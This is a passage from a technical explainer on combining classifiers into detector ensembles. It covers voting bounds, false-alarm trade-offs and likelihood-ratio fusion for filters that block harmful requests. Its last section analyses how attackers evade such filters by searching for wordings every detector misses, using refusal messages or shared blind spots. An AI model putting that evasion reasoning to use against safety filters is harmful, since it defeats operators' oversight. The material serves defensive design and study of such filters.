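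A single tied input makes an ensemble incompetent under this condition, because the left side is zero at t = 1/2. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) propose to break ties by giving one member slightly more weight, and prove that a slightly weaker version of the condition is then enough. W has to be computed with the adjusted weights, because otherwise two detectors that always disagree would pass even if the favoured one were always wrong.

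#### The disagreement-error ratio

Theisen and colleagues relate their ensemble improvement rate, the relative gain over the average member, to the disagreement-error ratio, D/L. For two classes and a competent ensemble,

$$\frac{D}{L}-1\;\le\;\text{improvement rate}\;\le\;\frac{D}{L}.$$

The ratio for the five detectors is 1.2, so voting must remove at least 20% of the average member's error. The upper limit of 120% is uninformative because no ensemble can remove more than 100%. Voting actually removes 50%.

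The lower limit restates the bound of 2J. The upper limit holds even without competence. Voting can correct a member's mistake only where that member disagrees with the majority. The majority's answer is the one a randomly picked member is most likely to give, so members disagree with it no more often than they disagree with each other. The vote's error rate can therefore be at most D below the members' average, so a low disagreement rate rules out a large gain. If detectors err on 10% of inputs on average and D is 2%, the vote will err on at least 8%.

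With K classes the lower limit becomes

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{D}{L}-\frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

For ten classes this is 1.8·D/L − 2.6, which is positive only when D/L exceeds 1.44. More disagreement is needed because two members that give different answers may both be wrong.

For equally accurate two-class members, D/L is above 1 only if the effective number of members exceeds 2(1−L)/(1−2L). This threshold is always above 2, and is 2.7 at an average error of 20%. Kohli's judges on RewardBench have an effective number of 1.99, so they would fall short of the threshold if treated as equally accurate. Even assuming competence would then guarantee only that voting does no worse than the average judge.

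### What experiments found in 2023 and 2024

Theisen and colleagues tested their theory on images, film reviews, tables of chemical and medical data, and seven language tasks. The ensembles included random forests, ResNet18 image networks trained from different random starts, Bayesian neural networks sampled from a distribution over possible weights, and 25 versions of BERT, an early language model.

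Competence held in almost every case, including for image networks tested on corrupted pictures. BERT ensembles violated it slightly on two language tasks, MRPC and SST-2, possibly because of noise in small test sets. These results are encouraging for ensembles of similar members, but they are weaker evidence about mixtures of unlike detectors, because the members of each ensemble came from a single training procedure.

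The improvement rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement-error ratio as the researchers varied the size of the members. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on thyroid data. Part of this fit may come from the definitions, since both quantities have the average error rate in the denominator. The slope also differed between random forests and other classifiers on the same data, which the theory does not explain. A team therefore can't use the line fitted to one kind of ensemble to forecast the improvement rate of another.

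The clearest practical finding was that ensembles of networks improved much less when their members interpolated, meaning that they made no errors on their own training data. Every ResNet18 ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. The BERT models were large relative to their training sets, and their ratio was below 1 on all seven tasks. With random-feature classifiers, both the ratio and the improvement peaked when the members were just large enough to fit the training data, then declined as the members grew further.

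Random forests were an exception. Both quantities stayed level because a tree stops growing once it classifies its training data perfectly. Bayesian networks, which did not fit their training data perfectly, also had ratios above 1 and large improvements.

At a ratio of 0.9, the upper limit still allows voting to remove 90% of the average error. The small gains at ratios below 1 are therefore more an experimental result than a consequence of the theorem.

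#### Forecasting a larger ensemble from three members

The bounds are often too loose to be useful for prediction. When Kim, Theisen and colleagues calculated the C-bound and the competence bound for ResNet18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, both were much larger than the average member's error rate. They therefore measured how loose the second-order bound is. They defined polarization, η, as the probability that more than half of the members are wrong, divided by J. It is the smallest factor that could replace the 4 in the bound.

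Polarization can be as high as 4, but is at most 2 for a competent ensemble. It is 1.25 for the five detectors. For image networks, it was close to or below 4/3 across several architectures and training settings. Kim and colleagues conjecture that it is below 4/3 for all ensembles of independently trained interpolating networks. The conjecture remains unproven, and one of the interpolating ensembles in their tests had a polarization above 4/3.

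A forecast also needs the disagreement rate of the larger ensemble. Self-pairs make up 1/N of all pairs and never disagree, so D grows in proportion to (N−1)/N, apart from random variation between members. Three members are enough for an estimate. With two classes, the forecast for N members is

$$\text{vote error}\approx\frac43\left(L-\frac{3(N-1)}{4N}\,D_3\right),$$

where D₃ is the disagreement rate for three members, self-pairs included. With more classes, a correction accounts for pairs of members that give different wrong answers.

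Suppose three members have an average error of 20% and each pair disagrees on 30% of inputs, so D₃ is 20%. The ensemble's predicted error rate is 13.3% with these three members, 10.7% with five and 6.7% with an unlimited number. Going from three members to five would give about 40% of the improvement possible from adding members.

Kim and colleagues compared such forecasts with actual voting errors for ResNet18 on four image collections and for MobileNet, a smaller network, on handwritten digits. The forecasts were very close to the actual errors. The method assumes that new members come from the same training procedure as the first three, so it can help decide whether to train more copies of a detector, but not whether to add a detector of a different kind. The factor of 4/3 also makes the result an estimate rather than a guarantee.

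### Guarantees from a finite sample

L, J and D are averages over all future inputs, so nobody can measure them exactly. A guarantee must allow for the chance that the labelled sample was unusually easy. It must also allow for tuning, because weights chosen to do well on a sample will do better on it than on future inputs.

PAC-Bayesian analysis handles both problems. ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct".) The main theorem of *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* turns the second-order bound into one that an engineer can compute from a sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every set of voting weights ρ and every λ between 0 and 2:

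$$\text{vote error}\le 4\left(\frac{\hat J}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{\lambda\,(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right).$$

- **Ĵ** is the joint error rate in the sample, averaged over pairs of members with the voting weights ρ.
- **n** is the number of labelled inputs. They must be independent draws from the distribution that the ensemble will face, and the members must not have trained on them.
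- **π** is a set of starting weights fixed before anyone looks at the sample, usually equal weights.
- **KL(ρ‖π)** is the sum of ρᵢ ln(ρᵢ/πᵢ) over the members. It measures how far the final weights have moved from the starting weights, and is the price of tuning. From equal starting weights, it is zero if nothing changes and ln N if one member receives all the weight. The factor of 2 is there because the bound concerns pairs.
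- **δ** is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
- **λ** balances the two terms. Because the theorem holds for all values of λ at once, one can choose the value that gives the lowest bound.

With equal weights, a joint error rate of 8% and δ = 5%, the bound is 49% for 1,000 inputs, 37% for 10,000 and 34% for 100,000. With more data, it gets closer to 32%, the value of the second-order bound itself, but never falls below that value.

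If the ensemble is already final, testing it directly on fresh data gives a much tighter bound than the PAC-Bayesian one. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, quote a standard bound for a single fixed classifier, based on the exact binomial distribution. If a finished ensemble errs on 100 of 1,000 fresh inputs, its true error rate is below about 12% with 95% confidence under this bound. The looser PAC-Bayesian bound is worth using when a team has already used its labelled data to choose the weights and has no fresh sample left.

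Random forests don't need a separate test sample, because each tree trains on a resample that omits about 37% of the training inputs, and those can serve as its test data. A pair of trees can be tested together only on the inputs that both omitted, about 14% of the total. In the bound, n is the size of the smallest such overlap.

Another version of the theorem, for two classes, estimates the joint error rate from errors on labelled inputs and disagreements on unlabelled ones. Disagreement rates converge slowly, so as a rule of thumb this version helps only when the number of unlabelled inputs exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled inputs, that means more than a million unlabelled ones. A detector on a busy service might see that many, but its traffic must come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

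#### Using a bound to choose the weights

In tests on 16 data sets with forests of 100 trees, the second-order bound was tightest on only five. The first-order bound was tightest on most of the others, even though it ignores shared errors. The first-order bound benefits from the larger samples available for single trees, and a forest's trees often share too many errors for the second-order bound to be lower.

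The second-order bound was better, however, for setting the weights. Minimising the first-order bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the most accurate trees and made the forest less accurate on new data in every data set. Minimising the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees and typically did not reduce accuracy. A tighter bound is therefore not always a better guide for building the ensemble.

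Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five different kinds of classifier: a linear discriminant, nearest neighbours, a decision tree, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Their accuracies varied more than those of trees in a forest, which makes this experiment closer to a mixture of detectors. Weights from the second-order bounds almost always beat equal weights. Minimising the first-order bound gave nearly the same results as picking the best single classifier. It beat the equally weighted vote on some data sets and lost to it on others.

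### What a gain over the best member would require

None of these bounds includes the best member's error rate. A bound below the members' average error rate is therefore enough to show that the vote beats the best member only when all members are equally accurate. Otherwise, the upper bound on the vote's error rate must be below a lower bound on the best member's error rate. In the five-detector example, the competence bound of 16% would show that the vote beats the best detector if that detector were known to err on more than 16% of inputs.

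Comparing the vote and the best member on the same inputs needs much less slack, because the many inputs on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. Each input scores +1 if only the vote is wrong, −1 if only the best member is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the vote's error rate minus the best member's. A certificate of improvement proves, at a stated confidence, that the mean score over future inputs is negative.

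The split-kl inequality of Wu and Seldin suits such three-valued scores. It subtracts a lower limit for the share of −1 scores from an upper limit for the share of +1 scores, using half of the accepted risk for each limit. Both limits come from the kl inequality, which is very tight for quantities that can take only two values.

Suppose that on 1,000 inputs the vote corrects 50 of the best member's mistakes and spoils 30 of its right answers. The measured gain is 2 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the share of spoiled answers could be as high as 4.7% and the share of corrected ones as low as 3.3%, so the vote could be 1.4 points worse than the best member. With the same proportions on 10,000 inputs, the spoiled share is at most 3.5% and the corrected share at least 4.4%, so the gain is at least 0.9 points at the same confidence.

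The inequality requires a reference classifier chosen independently of the test sample. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, compares selection from limited data to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough archers, a poor one may win by luck. A team can choose the member that does best on one labelled sample and test the vote against it on another. This certifies a gain only over that member, which may not have the lowest true error rate.

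The team may not know which member is truly best, so it can compare the vote with all N members and allow each comparison an error probability of δ/N. If every comparison shows a gain, the vote beats the best member with confidence at least 1 − δ. With five members and 10,000 inputs, the vote in the example above would still pass this stricter test against a member with those counts.

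## Combining detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

The bounds on the majority vote limit the error rate, which treats misses and false alarms alike, but the operator has to limit false alarms separately. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter that checks a million harmless requests a day turns away 10,000 of them, so the operator fixes a rate that users will tolerate and then tries to catch as many harmful requests as possible. Each detector added to the filter produces its own false alarms, so a gain in detection may push the false-alarm rate above that limit.

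### Any, all, or at least k

The majority vote is one of a family of rules that flag an input when at least k of N members flag it. With k = 1 (the "any" rule), one member can raise the alarm, and with k = N (the "all" rule), every member must agree. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015), on detecting radio pulses, describes the trade-off, in which the "any" rule detects more but has more false alarms than the "all" rule.

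Two hypothetical detectors each catch 80% of harmful inputs and flag 1% of harmless ones. Assuming they are independent within each class, one detector's output carries no information about the other's once we know whether the input is harmful. Under this assumption, if the pair flags an input when either detector does, it misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful inputs and flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless ones. If it flags an input only when both detectors do, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of harmful inputs and flags 0.01% of harmless ones.

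Without independence, the individual rates still limit what the pair can do:

- **Any member flags.** The ensemble misses an input only if every member misses it, so its miss rate is at most the smallest member's. Each of its false alarms is also a false alarm of at least one member, so its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of theirs.
- **All members flag.** Here the limits swap. The false-alarm rate is at most the smallest member's, and the miss rate is at most the sum.
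- **At least k flag.** Every false alarm of the ensemble needs false alarms from k members, so the ensemble's rate is at most the sum divided by k. A miss needs N − k + 1 members to miss, so the miss rate is at most the sum of the miss rates divided by N − k + 1.

For five detectors with the same individual rates as the pair, the limits compare with the independent case as follows.

| Members that must flag | Detection, independent | False alarms, independent | Lowest possible detection | Highest possible false alarms |
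|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 4.9% | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.001% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 32.8% | almost none | 0% | 1% |

An ensemble can reach both limits in the same row at once, because detection depends only on harmful inputs and false alarms only on harmless ones. Under the "any" rule, this happens when all five detectors miss the same attacks but no two flag the same harmless request. The ensemble then raises five times as many false alarms as one detector and catches no additional attacks.

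### The comparison with one rethresholded detector

If either of two independent detectors can raise the alarm, the pair catches 96% of harmful inputs, compared with 80% for one detector. This comparison is unfair because the pair also raises twice as many false alarms. A single detector that computes a score could also catch more harmful inputs if its threshold were lowered to give the same false-alarm rate as the pair.

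How much a single detector gains from a lower threshold depends on how its scores are distributed. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes. If the detector catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, the class averages are about 3.17 standard deviations apart, and lowering the threshold until 2% of harmless inputs are flagged raises detection to 87%. The independent pair still detects far more. But a pair with a 2% false-alarm rate beats 87% only if the second detector catches at least a third of the attacks that the first one misses. If it catches fewer, the operator would do better to keep one detector and lower its threshold.

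To keep the independent pair's combined false-alarm rate at 1%, each detector needs a higher threshold, so that it flags only about 0.5% of harmless inputs. Each then catches 72% of harmful inputs. Together they catch 92%, while a single detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 80%.

When the members differ in quality, the "any" rule can do worse than the best member alone. Suppose the 80% detector is combined with an independent one that catches 30% and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Together they catch 86% with a false-alarm rate of 5.95%, but the stronger detector alone would catch 95% if its threshold were reset to give that same false-alarm rate. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* warns that this can happen when the members differ greatly in quality, and recommends choosing all the thresholds together for a given false-accept rate. If the rates are known exactly, a joint search under the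 "any" rule can't do worse than the best member, because it can set the other members' thresholds so high that they never fire.

In practice, a classifier's false-alarm rate has to be estimated from data, so one cannot simply reject every classifier above the permitted rate, as Scott points out in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*. A detector that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless test inputs could have a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%, at 95% confidence. A difference in thresholds that shifts the rate within this range can be mistaken for a difference between detectors.

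### The likelihood ratio

Counting flags is only one way to combine detectors. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best rule for a fixed false-alarm rate. Let y stand for the outputs of all members on one input, whether votes or scores. Let f₁(y) be the probability (or density) of those outputs on harmful inputs and f₀(y) the same on harmless ones. The rule compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold τ:

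$$\text{flag if } \frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}>\tau,\qquad \text{pass if } \frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}<\tau.$$

When the ratio equals τ, the rule flags with a fixed probability. One chooses τ and that probability so that the false-alarm rate equals the permitted rate α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that uses the same outputs and has a false-alarm rate of at most α has a higher detection rate.

Flagging a pattern of outputs y adds f₀(y) to the false-alarm rate and f₁(y) to the detection rate. The best rule therefore flags patterns in decreasing order of f₁(y)/f₀(y), the detection gained per unit of false alarm, until the false-alarm rate reaches α. If always flagging the last pattern would push the rate above α, the rule flags it only part of the time, so that the rate equals α.

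Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to detectors that output only "flag" or "pass", with no assumption of independence. In one of their examples, two detectors produce these patterns:

| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Share of harmful inputs | Share of harmless inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| pass | pass | 20% | 10% | 2 |
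| pass | flag | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| flag | pass | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

Detector 1 alone catches 60% of positives at a 40% false-alarm rate, and detector 2 alone catches 70% at 60%. The two output patterns that most strongly indicate a positive are the ones in which the detectors agree, so the optimal rule at a 20% false-alarm rate flags an input when both detectors flag it or neither does. This rule catches 70% of positives. No vote with positive weights can reproduce it, because a vote that flags an input that neither detector flagged must flag every input.

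Real detectors will seldom behave this oddly, but the example shows that "any", "all" and every weighted vote can be suboptimal when outputs are dependent. Barreno and colleagues also prove that when detectors are independent and each better than chance, the "any" and "all" rules are always among the optimal ones, each at its own false-alarm rate.

When the two 80% detectors have fixed thresholds and report only votes, the optimal rule at a 1% false-alarm rate flags every input that both flag and half of those that only one flags. This rule catches 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 80%, the same as one detector alone. The 92% at the same false-alarm rate came from moving the thresholds, which requires scores.

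Using the lemma also requires knowing how often each pattern occurs in each class. Five detectors produce 32 patterns, so the lemma requires sorting only 32 ratios, whereas an exhaustive search would cover about four billion yes-or-no rules. But the number of patterns doubles with each new detector, and many will be rare or missing in a labelled sample. Barreno and colleagues estimated the pattern frequencies by counting, using five classifiers on four public data sets. They report that the method worked well even with too little data for good estimates, and that handling patterns with a zero count as special cases worked better than adding one to every count.

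#### When the ratio becomes a sum

If the members are independent within each class, f₁ and f₀ are products over the members, and the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per member. Let member i have detection rate dᵢ and false-alarm rate aᵢ. Then

$$\log\frac{f_1(y)}{f_0(y)}=\sum_{\text{flags}}\log\frac{d_i}{a_i}+\sum_{\text{passes}}\log\frac{1-d_i}{1-a_i}.$$

Engineers know this as the Chair–Varshney rule. Its weights reduce to the log-odds weights for independent voters when each member is equally accurate on both classes.

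For a detector that flags 80% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones, a flag adds 4.38 to the sum of log-likelihood ratios and a pass subtracts 1.60, so one flag outweighs two passes. With three such detectors that err independently, and harmful and harmless inputs equally common, flagging an input when any member flags it gives the lowest error rate. This rule errs on 1.9% of inputs, while the majority vote errs on 5.2%.

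If independent members all have the same rates, the sum depends only on how many of them flag, and the optimal rule is to raise an alarm when at least k members flag, as *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) points out that counting flags is also practical because it doesn't require knowing the individual rates.

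When members are dependent, adding up the terms counts shared evidence more than once. If two of three detectors are copies of each other, the sum counts their output twice and the third detector's once. Independence within each class also fails when some attacks are harder than others for every detector, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### Averaging scores that are correlated

A vote records only which side of a threshold a score fell on, so it treats an input just below the threshold the same as one far below it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) cites several studies in which combining scores worked better than combining votes but required sending more data. A model with normally distributed scores shows how large the difference can be and how much correlation reduces it.

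Suppose every detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, with a mean of 0 on harmless inputs and 2 on harmful ones. Within each class, any two detectors' scores have correlation r, which is different from the error correlation φ. For a single detector, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33. This is above the average harmful score, so the detector catches only 37% of harmful inputs.

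Averaging N scores leaves the two means where they were and reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + (N−1)r)/N. Measured in the new standard deviation, the distance between the classes grows, and

$$\text{detection rate}=F\!\left(2\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}}-2.33\right),$$

where F(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The fraction under the root is the effective number of members, with r in place of φ.

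| Detectors averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 49% | 41% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% | 60% | 44% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 96% | 67% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 98% | 69% | 46% |

Five independent detectors catch almost everything. If the detectors have a correlation r of 0.5, five catch 60%, and infinitely many would catch 69%. Two independent detectors would also catch 69%, because the effective number of independent detectors never exceeds 1/r.

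In this model, the log likelihood ratio is a constant plus a positive multiple of the average score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the average therefore gives the highest detection rate that any combination of the scores can reach at a 1% false-alarm rate, so better weights cannot raise these figures.

Voting catches noticeably less than averaging the scores. When the five independent detectors share one threshold, set for each voting rule so that the ensemble has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the "any" rule catches 65%, the "all" rule 81% and the majority vote 92%, compared with 98% for the average.

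The average needs its own threshold. If an operator averages five independent detectors but keeps the single-detector threshold of 2.33, there will be almost no false alarms, but detection will fall from 37% to 23%, because the averaged scores of harmful inputs cluster more tightly around 2, below the threshold.

Equal averaging can also fail when the detectors are unequal. Suppose a second detector has class means only 0.5 apart and a correlation of 0.5 with the first. The plain average catches 19%, about half the 37% that the better detector catches alone. The optimal weights, in the ratio 3.5 to −1, raise detection to 40%. The weak detector gets a negative weight because its score mostly reflects noise that it shares with the strong one, so subtracting it removes some of that noise.

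The model's weakest assumption is that scores are normally distributed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless inputs, where the distribution of real scores may be far from normal. If those inputs are unusual documents that every detector scores highly, a correlation measured over all harmless traffic will understate how often the detectors raise false alarms together.

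### What averaging guarantees, and for which loss

One guarantee for averaging requires neither normally distributed scores nor independence, and people often cite it as the reason ensembles work. It applies to any convex loss. A loss is a numerical penalty for how far a score is from the truth, and it is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. Squared error and cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) are both convex.

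Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. If members output scores s₁ to s_N and the loss is ℓ, then

$$\ell\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\right)\le\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(s_i).$$

On every single input, then, the averaged score has a loss no higher than the members' average loss.

For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, calculated the gain exactly. If the true value is t and the average score is s̄, then

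$$(\bar s-t)^2=\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-t)^2-\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

The last term, called the ambiguity, is the spread of the members' scores around their average. Suppose three detectors give a harmful input (t = 1) the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with an average of 0.22. The average score is 0.6, the ambiguity is 0.06, and the ensemble's squared error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. The ensemble's error is guaranteed to be no greater than the members' average error, but it can exceed the best member's, as it does here, where the first detector's error is 0.01. Like the disagreement rate for two classes, the ambiguity can be computed without labels.

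Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this equation holds only for squared error and a plain average, though people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. With cross-entropy, averaging probabilities still never does worse than the average member, but the size of the gain depends on the true label.

Adding a member does not always improve an ensemble. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that the expected convex loss never rises as an ensemble grows if its members are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Adding a copy of one member breaks this condition. For example, averaging two independent, unbiased members with the same variance gives half the expected squared error of a single member, but adding a copy of the first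 raises it to 5/9.

#### Error counts are not convex

A detector's operator counts misses and false alarms, so the error on each input is either 0 or 1 and jumps at the threshold. This step function is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that averaging the scores gives an error no higher than the members' average error. Suppose three detectors score a harmful input at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, with the threshold at 0.5. Two of the three flag it, so the members' average error is 1/3. Their average score is 0.4, so the ensemble misses the input and its error is 1.

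Voting has the same problem. Wood and colleagues restate Brown and Kuncheva's equation for the majority's error on an input when there are two classes. The error equals the members' average error minus the share of members that disagree with the majority if the majority is right, or plus that share if it is wrong. Disagreement is therefore useful when the majority is right, but when it is wrong, the vote discards the correct answers of the members that disagree.

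Mattei and Garreau observed the difference between the two kinds of loss in a medical task. They trained a network to tell melanomas from a benign skin condition and formed ensembles using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On the 443 test images, the cross-entropy fell steadily as the ensemble grew, while the accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images an infinitely large ensemble would get right and fell on the others, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

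The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate has no such guarantee either. In the example with unequal detectors, the strong one catches 37% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and the weak one catches 3%, an average of 20%. Their averaged score catches 19%, slightly below that average. A lower cross-entropy therefore does not prove that an ensemble catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

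### One detector per type of attack

Averaging works well for detectors that all look for the same thing. An operator may instead have specialists, each good at recognising one type of attack and poor at the rest. If only one of them recognises an input, averaging in the others' scores weakens its alarm. For this case, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) propose a rule that requires no training data in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*.

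Each specialist k outputs a probability qₖ that the input is an attack. The defender does not know which type of attack is coming, and looks for one probability q that is close to every specialist's output, including the furthest:

$$\min_q\;\max_k\;\left[q_k\log\frac{q_k}{q}+(1-q_k)\log\frac{1-q_k}{1-q}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the KL divergence, which measures how poorly q approximates qₖ. The solution is a weighted average of the specialists' outputs, with weights that change with each input. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative method, computes these weights. The detector then flags the input if q exceeds a threshold.

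With two classes, the solution depends only on the lowest and highest outputs, because the divergence is always largest at one of them. If one specialist gives 0.95 and three give 0.05, q is 0.5, whereas the plain average is 0.275. Adding more specialists at 0.05 would lower the average further but leave q unchanged, so a lone alarm isn't diluted, as under the "any" rule. The drawback is that three alarms and one pass also give 0.5, so corroborating alarms add nothing, and a lone false alarm raises q as much as a correct one.

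The optimality claim requires that, for every type of attack, at least one detector accurately separates clean inputs from attacks of that type. Otherwise, the formula only finds a compromise among outputs that may all be wrong. The rule also minimises a worst-case divergence, which Granese and colleagues substitute for an objective they could not compute. The operator can set the threshold on q to meet a chosen false-alarm rate, but the optimality result does not show that the rule maximises detection at that rate.

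The error rate on a type of attack that no specialist detector covers is at most the error rate on known attacks, plus a distance between the known and new attacks, plus a term for any change in how inputs should be labelled. The distance can be as large as 2, and an error rate never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when the new attack closely resembles the known ones.

They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using four small networks that detect altered images. Each network was trained on attacks built with a different objective. They compared the combined networks with NSS, a stronger single detector based on the statistics of natural images. They counted a success only when a detector caught every attack variant made from the same image.

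In one CIFAR-10 test, the combination had an AUROC of 92.1%, against 76.1% for NSS. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input. The combination also did better on attacks that change the image a lot, but slightly worse on some that change it only a little, which resembled the attacks NSS was trained on. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, so we can't tell from these figures which detector catches more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

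The attackers in these experiments knew everything about the image classifier they were trying to fool but nothing about the detectors, so the attacks were static with respect to the detectors. Granese and colleagues argue that redundancy would make an adaptive attack on several detectors difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, but they leave testing this to future work.

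## What an attacker does to the independence assumption

An attacker who knows about a filter can keep trying until something gets through. If one member's flag is enough to block an input, the attacker needs a harmful input that every member misses. If the ensemble uses a majority vote, the attacker needs one that more than half of the members miss. Error rates on random inputs measure how common such inputs are, but an attacker only has to find one.

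### Searching for one joint failure

Suppose that a harmful request has a great many possible wordings, and that each of three detectors misses 10% of them, independently of the others. A filter that flags a request when any of the three does so misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the wordings. If an attacker tries wordings at random and each gets through with probability m, the first success takes 1/m attempts on average. The probability of at least one success in T attempts is

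$$1-(1-m)^T.$$

An attacker needs 10 attempts on average to evade a single detector and 1,000 to evade all three together. The chance of success against all three is 63% within 1,000 attempts and 95% within 3,000.

The longer search can still help the operator a lot. If the service closes an account after 50 attempts, the attacker gets past a single detector 99.5% of the time but past all three only 4.9% of the time. An attacker who can open new accounts just continues the search. A majority vote loses most of the gain, because 2.8% of wordings get past at least two of the three detectors, so the average search takes only 36 attempts.

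If every detector misses something, independence also means that some wordings get past all of them. The filter can catch everything only if the misses are dependent in a helpful way, so that at least one detector catches each wording. Similarly, the fragile classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' example formed a robust majority because no two of them failed at the same point.

Random testing can hardly rule out joint failures. If the filter catches all of 1,000 random wordings, its miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker trying random wordings would get one past the filter after about 330 attempts on average.

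Attackers can also learn which inputs to try when, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same inputs are difficult for every detector. Suppose each detector misses half the wordings in the same fifth, independently of the others, and none elsewhere. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5% of wordings now get past all three, so a random search takes 40 attempts on average instead of 1,000. An attacker who discovers which fifth is difficult needs only eight, fewer than the 10 random attempts needed to get past one detector.

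The figure of 1,000 also assumes that a refusal reveals nothing except that the filter refused. If the refusal message names the detector that raised the alarm, the search may be much shorter.

### Where Condorcet's argument still holds

Majority voting can still help against an attack if the members' errors on the attacked inputs meet the classical conditions. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this in two theorems about majority votes among models from a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one on the training data. The proofs would work for any models.

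Suppose a rule, random or not, alters each input, and each of N members errs on the altered inputs with probability at most p, where p is below 1/2 and the errors are independent. If N is odd, the first theorem bounds the majority vote's error rate under attack by (4p(1−p))^(N/2). This is the earlier bound for independent voters, except that p now limits each member's error rate under attack instead of its ordinary error rate. At p = 0.3, the bound is 38% for 11 members and 1.2% for 51.

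The second theorem allows dependence. If the error correlation between any two members on the altered inputs is between −φ and φ, the vote's error is at most the C-bound for members that all err with probability p and all have correlation φ. For p = 0.3, as the number of members grows, this bound levels off at 21% when φ is 0.05 and at 51% when φ is 0.2. This limit is below 30% only if φ is below about 0.08.

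#### Attacks aimed at one model

The theorems are most useful when the attacker computes an attack against one model and the operator uses others. Suppose the attack fools its target on every input. With two classes, another model errs on an attacked input exactly when it agrees with the target, so its error rate is one minus the rate at which the two disagree on attacked inputs. That error rate is below 1/2 only if they disagree on more than half of those inputs. Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which two models' error rates on the attacked inputs differ by at most their disagreement rate there.

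This is a lot of disagreement for two accurate models. If each is right on 90% of ordinary inputs, they can disagree on at most 20% of those, so the attack itself has to make them disagree more often.

For linear models, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features, the effect depends on the angle between the weight vectors. Suppose that an attacker moves each input by a distance η in the direction that hurts the target most. The margin of another model, with its weights scaled to length 1, then falls by

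$$\eta\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. A model with the same weights as the target loses the full η, one at 60 degrees loses half, and one at 90 degrees loses nothing. Models whose boundaries are parallel give no protection against one another's attacks, however many there are. (Certificates based on gradient diversity use the same geometry.)

In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree and measured the other trees' accuracy on the same altered inputs. The more a tree's predictions on ordinary data differed from the best tree's, the more accurate it tended to stay. An operator who notices an attack on one tree could therefore switch to a very different one without retraining.

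#### Attacks aimed at the vote

An attacker who targets the whole ensemble can make its members' errors coincide. Suppose the attacker can fool six of eleven members on half of all inputs, a different six each time, and none on the other half. The majority vote is then wrong on 50% of inputs. Each member errs on 6/11 of the attacked half, or 27% of all inputs, so every member still meets the condition that p is below 1/2. But the errors occur six at a time, which raises φ to 0.31.

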